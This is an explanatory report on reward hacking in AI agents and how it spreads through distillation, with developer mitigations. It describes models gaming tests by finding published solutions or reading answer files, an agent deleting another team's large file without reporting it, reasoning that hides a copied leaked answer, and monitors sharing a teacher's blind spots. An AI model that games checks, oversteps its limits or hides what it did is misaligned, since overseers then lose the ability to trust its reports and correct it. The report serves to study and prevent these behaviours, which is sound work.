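More routine cheating is common. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Some models searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. This cheating goes further than the guess-and-check shortcuts described earlier, which stay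 within the task.

Selecting trajectories by success can concentrate the problem. If a teacher cheats in a share $c$ of its attempts and always passes when it does, and its honest attempts pass with probability $p$, the share of cheating among the successful trajectories is

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,p}$$

With $p = 30\%$, a teacher that cheats in 0.8% of attempts produces successes of which 2.6% are cheats. If it cheats in 18.6% of attempts, 43% of its successes are cheats. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a security startup's public record of safety tests, gives these two cheating rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, respectively. The rates on a developer's own tasks will differ.

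The test behind these rates has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Open models are the easiest to study and learn from, but some cheat far more than the best closed ones, which complicates the choice of teacher.

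Removing examples of cheating from the training data may not stop a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test, which a solution could pass only by treating it as a special case. A system prompt encouraged the model to add the special case if it was needed to pass, and the model did so in 28% of its solutions. The researchers then kept only honest solutions, checked by a judge model and by hand, and fine-tuned the same model on them without that prompt. Afterwards it cheated more often than before training. When they left the prompt in the training data, it cheated less.

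This is the same procedure as prompt erasure, and here too the training text contained traces of the missing instruction. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, even though every solution was honest. The student apparently learned to think about the tests, which sometimes led it to cheat.

The same data made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training, but still more than when they were trained with the prompt left in. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on hidden signals between copies of one model. Azarbal and colleagues have not tested training on the solutions without the reasoning, which would show how much the reasoning contributes. The main training set had only 146 examples, all of one kind of task.

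Models can also copy cheating from text in their prompts, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. A developer who puts a teacher's cheat into a skill file as a warning may therefore spread it.

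### When the overseer has the same fault

Small models are cheap enough to monitor other models continuously, so a company might distil both an agent and its monitor from one teacher. If both inherit the same fault from the teacher, the monitor may not report it in the agent. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of faults. Together they miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they learned from the same teacher and miss the same faults.

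This risk is an inference from the transfer experiments, which measured how students act and choose. Neither Dang and colleagues nor Tang and Yen asked a student to judge another model's work. A model that takes a harmful option might still recognise it as harmful when asked. The closest measurement comes from the medical rubric experiment, but there the student partly learned to satisfy one family of judges, which is different from a student and its judge inheriting the same fault.

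Using a monitor from another family wouldn't solve the whole problem either. The auditor that passed almost all of the destructive teacher's plans was a Qwen model, while the teacher was a Llama model. The plans may have contained no visible sign of danger, because the danger appeared only in what the student did later.

Work that looks careful might also make human reviewers less careful. A reviewer who reads that an agent confirmed a fact in two sources has less reason to open either one. This too is an argument rather than a finding about agents that describe their checks, though the crowd workers who overrated ChatGPT imitations in 2023 made a similar mistake.

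*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) shows directly that written reasoning can hide a shortcut. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned from its rewards to copy an answer that had leaked into the prompt, but its reasoning looked like an ordinary solution. When the researchers removed or replaced the leaked answer, the model failed, which exposed the copying.

### What a developer can do

Choosing a teacher from another family sometimes reduces how much unwanted behaviour the student copies. In Dang and colleagues' one-turn test, destructive first actions rose by 34 points when the Llama teacher taught another Llama of the same size, and by 9 points when it taught Qwen2.5-7B. One of the three Qwen students was less destructive than the untrained model. But Granite acquired most of the difference between Tang and Yen's two Qwen teachers, so using a different family doesn't always prevent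 copying. It can also make teaching harder, since on-policy distillation works better when teacher and student reason in similar ways.

Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks, as well as inspecting the data. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the fault in their student. It scored about as well as the untrained model on tests of knowledge, science and maths, and students almost always obeyed instructions that prohibited destruction. Tang and Yen's students likewise showed no consistent difference on two standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

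Tests only reveal faults that someone thought to look for, and they have to match how people will use the model. The wolf preference was strong under one system prompt and nearly absent without it, so a developer should test with the released model's prompt. They should also test the exact model they intend to release, since the share of first actions that were destructive ranged from 9% to 60% across repetitions of the same training.

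To find out whether a fault came from the teacher, the developer needs a student trained on a control teacher. Without one, Dang and colleagues would have attributed the whole 34-point increase to the teacher's preference. Compared with the format-matched control, the increase was 29 points in the one-turn test and 20 when students could investigate. A control is easy to build when researchers planted the fault themselves, but nobody can produce a version of a commercial or public teacher that is identical except for an unknown fault. Instead, the developer can have another model do the same tasks in the same format and train a second student on the results. A difference between the students would show that the choice of teacher matters, but not which teacher is at fault.

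If the teacher turns out to have a fault, replacing its answers is probably better than cleaning them. Tang and Yen found that substituting answers from the original teacher made students avoid harm more often without significantly changing their accuracy. Cleaning the answers by leaving out the telltale tokens requires a second version of the teacher to compare with, and removed only part of the effect.

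Later safety training gave mixed results. Direct preference optimisation raised harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student from 28% to 66%. The original teacher's student reached 73% after the same training, and both students had started far below 66%. The Qwen student improved only from 31% to 39%. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered every student's harm avoidance, to between 3% and 8%.

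Cheating is easier to prevent while collecting trajectories than to remove afterwards. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instruction against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and instructions made four models cheat more. Automated screening also misses cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates from its monitor as lower bounds, and NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its transcript reviews.

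Changing the environment prevents shortcuts more reliably than instructing the teacher not to take them. The developer can block access to published solutions, move the answer files where the teacher cannot read them, and run the teacher again. They can also repeat a successful attempt with a known loophole closed and keep the trajectory only if the method still works.
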